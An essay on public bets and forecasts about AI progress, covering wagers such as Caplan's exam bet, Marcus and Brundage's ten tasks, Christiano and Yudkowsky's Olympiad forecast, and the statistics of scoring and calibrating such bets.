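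Caplan did not concede, saying that he might still win by luck and that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. The bet therefore remains open until January 2029, although most people who follow it treat it as decided. Manifold's traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning in early 2025.

A reader of *AI Bet!* had warned Caplan that someone who always applies the base rate will be right about 95% of inventions and miss every one that matters. The criticism is fair, though a 95% base rate is a reasonable starting point. Caplan's mistake was to adjust too little from it when he knew that a program could already earn a D. Another reader doubted that exam results mean anything for the economy, and Barnett had the same doubt about his own milestones.

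### Five pictures

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet Vitor, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, $100 that AI image generators would be able to follow instructions by June 2025. At the time they often mixed up the parts of a scene, for example by putting a hat on the wrong figure. Vitor thought this showed a basic lack of understanding that larger models would not fix. If both staked the same amount, the implied probability is 50%.

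They settled on five prompts, including a request for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model could make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

In September 2022, after only three months, Alexander announced that he had won. He had used pictures from Google's Imagen, which avoided drawing people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He had also judged the results himself. Vitor had not agreed to either decision, and readers pointed out details that were wrong. Alexander withdrew the claim. He won in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw the scenes properly.

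The phrase "right in every detail" caused the trouble. Someone who has waited months for a picture of a raven with a key in its mouth is likely to see one in an unclear image. Alexander had already been largely right about the speed of progress in 2022, and he would have lost little by waiting for Vitor or a neutral judge to agree.

### Bets still open in late 2026

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, took the boldest odds in any of these wagers. On 30 December 2024 he bet Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, gives the terms. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs a 91%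 chance of being right to break even, and Marcus needs 9%. A note added to the terms warns readers not to infer from this that Marcus lacks confidence.

Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults or close to it:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
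- learn almost any new video game within a few minutes or hours

The next two need expert skill:

- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description

The last four are at the limit of human ability or beyond it:

- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
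- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage wins only if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of the three prize-level tasks, which it has to do with little or no human help. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to be achieved, each would need about an 89% chance for him to break even. The eight-of-ten threshold favours the sceptic, whereas the two-of-seven threshold in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet favoured the optimists.

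An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from only 54 forecasters, gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. If 17% was right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000. Marcus has also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*. The bet itself excludes only "completely separate" systems for all ten tasks and allows some tailoring to each one, so it doesn't require a single system.

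Both men have promised to donate their own amounts whoever wins, so the result affects which charities benefit but not how much either man pays. If Brundage would have given his $20,000 away anyway, he gains control of Marcus's $2,000 by winning and loses control of his own $20,000 by losing. The odds are still 10:1 in control over donations.

The oldest wager still open dates from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000 for charity, and equal stakes imply a 50% chance. In the test, judges question a computer and several people by text and try to tell which is the computer. Many programs have passed short or casual versions, but these don't count. Under the bet's terms, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer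 must fool at least two judges. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which also excludes other Turing tests, put the chance of a pass at 63% in early 2025. Some of the doubt may be about whether anybody will organise such a long test, since Kapor wins if nobody does.

Besiroglu has bet on deep learning over program synthesis against Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize for AI reasoning, who backs program synthesis. Deep learning trains a large network on examples, while program synthesis searches for a short program that fits them. Traders on Manifold gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning in early 2025.

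Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, a fellow machine learning researcher, that a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language tasks on 1 January 2027. The Transformer is the network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. The loser's stake goes to charity. With less than three months left, Frankle looks very likely to win.

Both bets depend on categories that engineers have since blurred. Some language models now combine Transformer layers with layers of other kinds, and a neural network can write thousands of short programs and test each one. A losing bettor could argue that such a hybrid counts for his side. Frankle is probably safe from most such arguments because his bet says "Transformer-like".

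### When to give up

Conceding early usually costs little. In a bet at $500 a side, winning leaves someone $1,000 better off than losing, so conceding costs, on average, $1,000 times the chance of winning. At the 8% chance on Manifold, Barnett and Besiroglu would have given up $80 between them. At his own estimate of 10–15%, Caplan would have given up $100 to $150. These amounts are too small to explain much of the difference in how they behaved. Barnett said he preferred to settle the matter without delay and that winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting.

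His concession was also somewhat useful to the public, because it showed almost three years early that a prominent sceptic had changed his mind. But it settled the bet by his own opinion instead of the agreed test. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if events turned out differently. If AI progress had stopped in 2023, two people would have been recorded as losing a bet they had been right about.

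A bettor can also publish a new estimate without conceding. Remmelt Ellen bet Marcus Abramovitch, who is not related to Gary Marcus's wager, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus give the stakes as $5,000 from Remmelt against $25,000 from Marcus, and the implied probability as 16.67%. A crash means that at least two of three things happen:

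- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue in some quarter is below $8.5 billion

In the LessWrong discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt later cut his estimate of the chance of a crash to a quarter and then to one in eight. His expected loss was then $1,250, but he said he would stick to the bet. He is almost certain to lose, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. Readers learn as much from his revised estimates as they would from a concession, and the agreed test stays in place.

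When people bet on whether AI will do something by a certain date, usually only the sceptic has good reason to concede early, because the optimist can't lose until the deadline. Barnett, a sceptic, conceded with nearly three years left, while the optimists McCarthy and Michie had to wait for the match in Toronto.

### Who decides

Bettors have tried several kinds of judge, and each has a weakness. Caplan grades the exams in his own bet. He has been generous so far, giving GPT-4 seven more points than Barnett did, but the bet requires As on five of six exams, so one harsh grade could change the result. Tabarrok can throw out an unfair exam but can't change a grade.

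Marcus and Brundage will choose a panel of judges by mutual agreement and give it broad discretion. The judges must decide what AI could do at a modest cost, which the terms suggest might be $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. AI can therefore pass a task that nobody has asked it to attempt, so a lack of commercial interest won't decide the bet. But this also requires the judges to imagine a novel that no system has written and decide whether it would deserve a Pulitzer. They may take months after the deadline to reach a decision. The bettors have already made the proof-conversion task easier, after Daniel Litt raised concerns about how it was set up. It will now include only proofs that rely on results already in, or nearly in, computer-checked libraries, though AI must still succeed on all 20 papers, which will come from different areas of mathematics.

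Barnett and Besiroglu tried to write rules that would need no discretion, but the rules still had gaps. If the two sides disagreed about whether the dishwashing robot qualified, they would email the first author of the paper or video, who would have a strong interest in saying yes. The self-driving milestone required Tesla to publish error rates that included mistakes a human driver had corrected, so it could have gone unmet even if the cars were good enough, because Tesla could keep the figures private.

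A numerical test can also cause arguments about what the number means. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a LessWrong user's wager with Michael Vassar on the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any disagreement. One reader objected that a model might have seen similar problems in training. Others answered that the rules required the current year's exam, and that human contestants also practise on old problems. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal result. By then the terms were clear enough that people were left arguing only about what a gold medal shows about AI, a question outside the terms of the bet.

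### The wagers compared

The side that expected more from AI comes first, except in the bets on methods. The implied probability is the chance that the claim is true.

| Bettors | Claim | Deadline | Stakes | Implied probability | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and Michie v. Levy | A program beats Levy at chess | 1978 | £500 v. £500 at first | 50% | Levy won |
| Efros v. Malik | Object detection without extra labels matches R-CNN | September 2015 | One gelato from Malik | None | Malik won |
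| Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | At least two of seven milestones | 1 January 2026 | $500 v. $500 | 50% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | At least two of seven milestones | 1 January 2030 | $1,500 v. $500 | 75% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett v. Caplan | AI gets As on five of six exams | 30 January 2029 | $500 v. $500, with Barnett's paid in advance | 50%, or about 63% with interest | Open; Caplan expects to lose |
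| Alexander v. Vitor | AI draws three of five scenes correctly | June 2025 | $100 | 50% if stakes were equal | Alexander won |
| LessWrong user v. Vassar | AI wins Olympiad gold | 2026 | $500 | 50% if stakes were equal | OpenAI announced gold in July 2025 |
| Brundage v. Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | $20,000 v. $2,000, for charity | 91% | Open |
| Kurzweil v. Kapor | A computer passes their Turing test | End of 2029 | $10,000 v. $10,000, for charity | 50% | Open |
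| Abramovitch v. Remmelt | The AI market crashes | End of 2026 | $25,000 v. $5,000 | 17% | Open; Remmelt expects to lose |
| Besiroglu v. Knoop | Deep learning against program synthesis | – | – | – | Traders favoured Besiroglu in early 2025 |
| Frankle v. Rush | A Transformer-like model still leads on most language tasks | 1 January 2027 | A donation to charity | – | Open; Frankle likely to win |

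## One question forecast by every method: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Two rival thinkers, a play-money market, a panel of experts and a pair of private bettors all forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each July, high school students sit two papers of three problems each, with four and a half hours per paper. A perfect score is 42 points. The score needed for gold changes every year with the students' results. In 2025 it was 35, equal to five complete solutions.

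### One bit of credit

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed in the Olympiad, debated the question with Yudkowsky in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out both forecasts the following February. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would earn gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked no money, but Yudkowsky would receive "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI got gold.

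To see what that means, imagine an onlooker who trusts both men equally and averages their forecasts, giving each a weight of one-half. If an AI gets gold, Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each man's weight by the probability he gave to that result. Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so he ends up with two-thirds of the weight and Christiano with one-third. One bit is one doubling of their relative weight:

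log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1.

If no AI gets gold, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, and his weight rises only from 50% to 52%. The gain in bits is also the difference between the two men's log scores. By their own estimates, Christiano expected to gain 0.04 bits and Yudkowsky 0.05. Unlike Ruth and Tom, they didn't have to bargain over odds.

In one reader's play-money version of the arrangement, both men start with 1,000 units and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, which implies a 10% chance of gold. If Yudkowsky won, he would finish with twice as much as Christiano. If Christiano won, he would finish about 8% ahead of Yudkowsky.

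Yudkowsky gave only a lower bound. Someone who says "more than 16%" can claim after a success that he meant 33%, which would have earned him two bits, and after a failure that he meant 16%. Christiano asked him to name any higher figure in advance, so that he would also lose more if he was wrong. Christiano later decided to score the forecast as exactly 16%.

Another reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, because neither man had spent long on the question, and suggested raising it by about 5% instead. Christiano largely agreed. The calculation assumes that the two forecasts followed directly from each man's theory of AI, but they came from a few hours' thought.

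### From 58% to a resolution

A reader opened a Manifold market that would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a comment on Christiano's post, one early trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. He thought it was a good bet but expected his points to be locked up for years.

Even 40% was far above Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts. Manifold's traders may have had foresight, but reluctance to tie up points may also have kept the price near 50%. The early price is therefore weak evidence that the traders understood the question better than the two men did.

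In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, enough for silver. Manifold's price stood at 69% soon afterwards. The performance would not have met Christiano's terms even with a higher score, because people had first translated the problems into formal mathematical language and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Both details come from DeepMind's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

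By early 2025 OpenAI had released stronger reasoning models and the price had passed 80%. Traders began arguing about what would count. One thought the market should be settled if a new model reached gold on the 2024 exam without having seen the problems. Another replied that Christiano had required an AI built before the contest. The original exchange could be read either way, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano joined the discussion and said he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

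Christiano later published detailed conditions, which appear in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to finish each day's paper in four and a half hours and choose a single proof for each problem. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. But he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He would have put the chance at 10%, instead of 8%, if models could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until the end of the year.

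The price fell to 45% at some point between that comment and the Olympiad. The stricter reading of the rules may have contributed. Traders also doubted the systems, and one on Manifold pointed out that DeepMind's could not do combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems under the contest's time limits. Google announced the same score two days later. The price rose to 93% after OpenAI's claim, and the market resolved Yes with Christiano's confirmation.

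### The same medal on Polymarket

Traders on Polymarket reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The contract *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* attracted 929 traders and about $1 million. In its last recorded trades, "Yes" cost a tenth of a cent.

The contract's terms probably explain the price. They named two sources for settling the contract, the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate prize for AI mathematics. The Grand Challenge required developers to make their AI open source before the contest began, which neither OpenAI nor Google had done. Yudkowsky had noticed this requirement in 2021 and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop a true forecast from being judged true. He and Christiano dropped the requirement, so their forecasts were about what AI could do.

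Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* also relied on outside bodies, requiring verification from the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the other prize. "Yes" cost 30 cents in about April 2025, after $88,019 of trading. A trader who was sure that an AI would solve five problems could still have thought 30 cents was too much, because the contract also depended on that verification.

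### Scoring the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked participants when an AI would win gold. The institute reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the result that occurred, and experts gave it 8.6%. The private bet is the LessWrong user's $500 wager with Michael Vassar, made at even odds in early 2023. The last column shows how many bits better or worse each forecast scored than Christiano's.

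| Forecast | When | Chance of gold | Brier score | Log score (bits) | Lead over Christiano (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 | 3.64 | – |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 | 2.64 | 1.00 |
| Manifold, before the early trade | Early 2022 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.79 | 2.86 |
| Manifold, after the early trade | Early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 | 1.32 | 2.32 |
| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.44 | −1.80 |
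| Experts | June–October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.54 | 0.10 |
| Private bet | Early 2023 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.64 |
| Manifold | July 2024 | 69% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 3.11 |
| Manifold | 2025, before the Olympiad | 45% | 0.30 | 1.15 | 2.49 |
| Manifold | July 2025, after OpenAI's claim | 93% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 3.54 |

Manifold scored better than the named forecasters and the tournament groups on every date in the table. Its Brier score was three times as high shortly before the contest as in July 2024. The 93% shouldn't count as a forecast of the result, because traders had already read OpenAI's announcement.

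The private bet appears to have done well, but its 50% is only a bound on what each man believed, so the score of 0.25 doesn't measure the accuracy of either man's own forecast. The bet also came after a year in which language models had improved rapidly at mathematics, so the bettors had seen evidence that Christiano and Yudkowsky had not.

The tournament groups had less excuse than Christiano because they forecast several months later, many of them after the best score on the MATH benchmark had jumped to 50%. Christiano had guessed that most AI academics would take his side, and the experts' 8.6% nearly matched his own forecast. The superforecasters did nearly two bits worse than the experts on the logarithmic score. The gap looks much smaller in Brier scores, which were 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts.

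All these scores come from one event, so Christiano's bad score can't show that he was overconfident. It is only evidence for one forecast over another, and by Christiano's own calculation it favours Yudkowsky's by two to one. An onlooker would need to see Yudkowsky win about seven such bets in a row to trust him a hundred times more than Christiano. Christiano said he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets.

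Christiano and Yudkowsky had tried to find more to bet on. They looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too would risk being badly wrong, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky suggested claims that he thought fitted Christiano's view of the future better than his own. One was that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended.

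In 2025 Christiano wrote that his Olympiad forecast was more likely to be mistaken than his average claim, because Yudkowsky had picked the claim he disagreed with most. Christiano also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task in his own field. He first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and the scores needed for medals. He attributed some of his error to faster progress than he expected, writing that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

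### The hardest problem

Christiano was more confident in a second forecast, giving less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads. To avoid arguments about which problem was hardest, he specified in advance that it would be problem 6 by default. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

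The exception mattered in 2024. Problem 6 that year was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 3. DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 but neither of the two combinatorics problems. If Christiano had named problem 6 without an exception, his critics could have said that an AI had solved it, although DeepMind's systems were almost certainly too slow to qualify.

In 2025 problem 6 was a combinatorics problem, so the rule selected it as the hardest, and neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved it. Christiano's second forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, was therefore right, with a Brier score of 0.0016 and a log score of 0.06 bits. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so the two can't be compared on it, and the one bit Yudkowsky won doesn't take this forecast into account.

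Readers had disagreed about how the two forecasts should relate. One thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to get gold, because organisers sometimes choose problems that are hard for people but easy for a computer. He pointed to an inequality from 2005 that a suitable program could prove in one line.

A former Olympiad medallist, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought gold was much more likely. He expected existing methods to solve most geometry problems, which would be worth 14 points in a year with two of them. An AI would then need only an easy combinatorics problem and one from algebra or number theory. In some years it could get 35 points while still far from able to solve a hard combinatorics problem. OpenAI's and Google's models scored exactly 35 in 2025, but they were language models that wrote ordinary proofs rather than the specialised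 solvers he had in mind.

Christiano had also expected a different route to gold. He worried mainly that a traditional theorem prover would get it in a year when 28 points were enough. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that need a new idea, and the 2025 contest gave him no reason to change his mind.

### What the medal showed about AI

Before the result, Christiano had also written down how a gold would change his forecasts. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves abruptly instead of gradually, from 30% to 50%.

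The first revision doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. This is consistent with his forecast if he thought the chance of gold was about 13% given transformative AI by 2040, and about 6% otherwise. On the same figures, four years without gold should have reduced the 25% to just under 24%.

He added that he would revise his views somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and would provide little evidence about whether AI progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete, since few had invested in proving theorems.

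Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) goes further, arguing that the medal revealed almost nothing new about what AI could do. Its evidence is the difficulty of the problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates every Olympiad problem on a scale where 5 is among the easiest and 50 is "brutal".

| 2025 problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by OpenAI's and Google's models |
|---|---|---|---|
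| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. In 2025, for only the second time since 2000, five problems were rated 25 or below for difficulty, and the sixth was one of the three hardest in that period. The exam could therefore show only that AI's ability lay somewhere between medium and extremely hard problems.

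Researchers already knew that AI systems could solve hard competition problems. In May 2025 Google had reported that a model solved a problem from the US national contest rated 30 for difficulty, and in 2024 DeepMind's system had solved one rated 40. Even problem 3, the hardest that the models solved in 2025, can be solved by a contestant who tries the obvious substitutions. Problem 1 takes a person one geometric insight, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same step.

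Epoch AI does credit the models with becoming more reliable. Each had a single submission and produced five long proofs without a logical gap, although no program could check such proofs automatically. That is a substantial achievement, since much valuable work is also hard to check. The result may still have taught little about how hard a problem AI could solve, even though traders had put the chance of gold at 45% shortly beforehand. A trader could know that level of difficulty quite well and still be unsure about the models' reliability or about the exam.

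Epoch AI and Christiano were also measuring from different dates. Someone who knew only what was known in February 2022 would have learned a great deal from the gold medal. By July 2025, anyone who followed the field had already learned most of it from the intervening results.

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) called medals a "fickle metric", because the score needed depends on what people find difficult. Christiano estimated that an AI able to solve the types of problem DeepMind's systems solved in 2024 would get gold in 10–20% of years, so the same system can win gold or miss it depending on the exam.

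If the 2025 exam had included a second hard combinatorics problem, the models might have missed gold, though the score needed for gold would probably have been lower too. If they had missed it, the same forecasts would have had very different Brier scores: 0.0005 for the superforecasters, 0.006 for Christiano, 0.03 for Yudkowsky and 0.20 for Manifold's last recorded price before the contest.

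## Whether private wagers are well calibrated

An analyst can test whether private wagers are good forecasts only by comparing the agreed odds with how often the events happen. Counting winners can't show this, because every wager has one winner and one loser.

The odds on a wager can be well calibrated even when the bettors are not. Ruth put the robot's chance of success at 60% and Tom put it at 10%, so they could have agreed on odds that implied 30%. If 30% of such robots succeed, those odds are well calibrated, though both bettors were badly wrong.

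The analyst also has to decide in advance which side of each bet to score. An even bet implies a 50% chance for each side, so an analyst who always scored the winner's claim would find that events given a 50% chance happened every time. For bets on AI, one workable rule is to score the side that predicted more progress.

### How many bets a test needs

Suppose the odds in a set of wagers imply 20%, but the events really happen 40% of the time. The number of independent bets needed to detect the error is about

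n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the implied probability and p₁ is the true one. The 1.96 limits the risk of rejecting correct odds to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting odds that are wrong. Smaller errors take far more bets to detect.

| Implied by the odds | True frequency | Independent bets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 36 |
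| 20% | 30% | 137 |
| 50% | 70% | 47 |
| 50% | 60% | 194 |

Among the dozen or so private wagers on AI capabilities, only five have both odds and an outcome: Levy's chess match, Barnett and Besiroglu's two bets on milestones, Alexander's bet with Vitor on pictures, and the bet with Vassar on the Olympiad. If Alexander and Vitor staked equal amounts, the odds imply that 2.75 of the five claims about AI would come true on average. Four did, counting Barnett and Besiroglu's concessions as losses. Well-calibrated odds would produce four or more about a quarter of the time, so these results give no reason to think the odds were miscalibrated, though they are hardly any evidence of good calibration.

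Even that calculation assumes that the five bets were independent. Barnett and Besiroglu's two bets used the same seven milestones, and Olympiad gold was one of them. If the outcomes of any two bets have a correlation of r, then n bets carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 36 bets are worth eight independent ones, and no number of bets is worth more than ten. A test might therefore never succeed if it used only bets on AI from the same few years, since a single advance in language models can settle many of them at once.

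No widely known study compares the odds of a large set of private wagers with their outcomes. An obvious place to try is Long Bets, a public register run by the Long Now Foundation that includes Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test. The register publishes the terms and each side's argument before anyone knows the result, so a bettor can't quietly drop a loss.

The best-known wagers on Long Bets are at equal stakes, so if the odds are well calibrated, the person who made the prediction should beat the challenger about 50% of the time. But it would take 194 independent, settled bets to detect a true rate of 60%, and many Long Bets wagers run for decades. Most are also about subjects other than AI.

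### Why few researchers bet

The bets that exist are also an unusual sample. The journal *AI Magazine* has a column, the AI Bookie, that helps AI researchers draw up bets and publishes them after peer review. In *Betting on bets* (2021), a report on the column's first three years, its editors Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker wrote that researchers universally approved of the idea but almost none offered a bet. The column had published only three full bets, about autonomous weapons, whether voice interfaces would become standard, and whether machine learning would outgrow human labelling.

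The editors got all three bets by what they call "arm twisting". One of the editors was a bettor in the first. The magazine's editor recruited the second pair of bettors at a conference. For the third, the editors took over a workshop for an hour, split the participants into groups and had each group argue both sides of a possible bet. One group kept going for almost a year.

Welty and colleagues suggest several obstacles to scientific bets. One side of every bet will be publicly wrong, and they put each bettor's chance of that at 50%, far higher than scientists are used to. Each bet takes months to write and earns less credit than a paper. Researchers are also trained to test hypotheses but not to find colleagues who truly disagree with them.

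Fear of embarrassment is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the only one. The column also published ten predictions by Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, and invited people to bet against them, but no one did. Some readers may have feared losing, but others may have agreed with him or, in line with Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, suspected that he knew more than they did. If most people agreed with Horvitz, the record of bets leaves out the forecasts that were most likely to be right.

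Drafting a bet can also keep it from being recorded. Welty and colleagues found that writing precise terms often changed what the two sides disagreed about, and eventually what they believed. If two people discover that they both put the probability at about 30%, they have nothing to bet on and nobody counts their forecast. The bets that are made come from people who still disagree after months of discussion, so at least one person in each bet is probably a poor forecaster on that subject.

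In 2021, the editors then proposed five bets of their own and asked researchers to choose sides. One was that within three years very large models would prove too expensive for their gains on specified problems. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing for AI. A researcher who had bet against the claim would probably have won, and would now have good evidence of foresight.

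### Offers that nobody accepted

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that artificial general intelligence would most likely exist by 2029. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes the terms. For Musk to win, AI would have to do at least three of five things. Four involve films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs, and reappear in Marcus's later bet with Brundage. The fifth was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

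The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other experts raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Musk had not replied by 3 June, when Wadhwa and Marcus published an article arguing that he should either take the bet or admit that his forecasts were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches".

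Musk's silence over those few days is weak evidence about what he believed. If he put his chance of winning above 50%, an even bet was worth taking. But $500,000 was trivial to him, as Wadhwa and Marcus admit, so he would have lost little by ignoring a profitable bet.

A more informative case began in February 2026, when Freddie deBoer, a writer who doubts that AI will transform the economy, offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. He defined "normal" with 17 conditions and would win only if all of them held. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists the conditions, which include unemployment no higher than 18%, real GDP no more than 35% above its February 2026 level, and labour productivity growth of no more than 8% in any year.

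Many readers thought the limits were absurdly generous. DeBoer replied in a comment on the economist Arnold Kling's blog that he had struggled to find limits that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break, since unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier.

The weakest condition is that no "occupational category" in official statistics may lose half its jobs. deBoer's readers pointed out that some of these categories are tiny. A reader of Kling's blog counted 23 major groups, but the government also publishes figures for about 800 detailed occupations, including one for interpreters and translators. "Category" could mean either, and the choice could decide the bet. If each category independently had a one in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs within three years, the chance that at least one would do so is 2% with 23 categories and 55% with 800.

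In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* put the probability of the condition on job categories at 71%, the one on productivity at 78%, and each of the other 15 at between 85% and 92%. If the conditions were independent, the chance that all 17 held would be only 8%, but Manifold's market on the whole set stood at 61% in late February.

The full set of conditions can't be more likely to hold than its least likely condition, so 61% is close to the maximum of 71%. At these prices, there is a 39% chance that at least one condition fails, and a 29% chance that the one on job categories does. Traders may have expected the conditions to fail together in one great upheaval, and they may also have priced the safest conditions too low. An 8% chance that income inequality will rise past a level far above today's looks like another overpriced long shot, and few traders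 would tie up points for three years to correct it.

Opinions differed widely even among people who read the conditions closely. One trader on Manifold thought almost none of the 17 had more than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. An automated account running on Anthropic's Claude put deBoer's chance of winning at 85–90%. Leaving aside the problem with job categories, Kling gave him about 60% in *AI and the Economy*, but expected many or all of his limits to be breached within six to eight years.

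Alexander declined the three-year bet but offered to take the same one for 2036. In his reply, which appears in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he wrote that his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that effects this large might take a few more years. DeBoer considered this a retreat from a bold claim to a safer one, according to *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him.

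Alexander's published forecasts don't imply mass unemployment by 2029, so that complaint isn't fair to him. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), written four months later, he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. Once AI had that ability, he gave a 25% chance that it would be doing half of those jobs in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten. If the two delays are independent, these figures imply about a 5% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by February 2029.

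DeBoer's limits could be breached well before AI did half of all knowledge work, so Alexander's chance of winning was higher than 5%. But even at Manifold's 39% probability, a $5,000 stake at even odds would have lost him $1,100 on average, so declining was sensible given his views.

Alexander's counteroffer is harder to reconcile with the same forecasts, which give only about a 20% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by early 2036. If he wanted an even bet for that date, he must have expected either that much smaller changes would break one of the limits or that some other shock would do so within ten years.

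### What a winning streak shows

Wagers as a class are hard to score, but Caplan keeps a public inventory of his. Metaculus describes a winning streak going back almost two decades, and the usual count is 23 straight wins before his bet with Barnett on economics exams.

If all 23 of Caplan's bets were at even odds and those odds were well calibrated, his chance of winning every one would be one in 8.4 million. Luck can't plausibly explain a perfect record at those odds, even if he is only the most successful of thousands of people who bet in public. He would have about an even chance of a perfect record if his true chance of winning each bet was 97%, and less than a 5% chance if it was below 88%.

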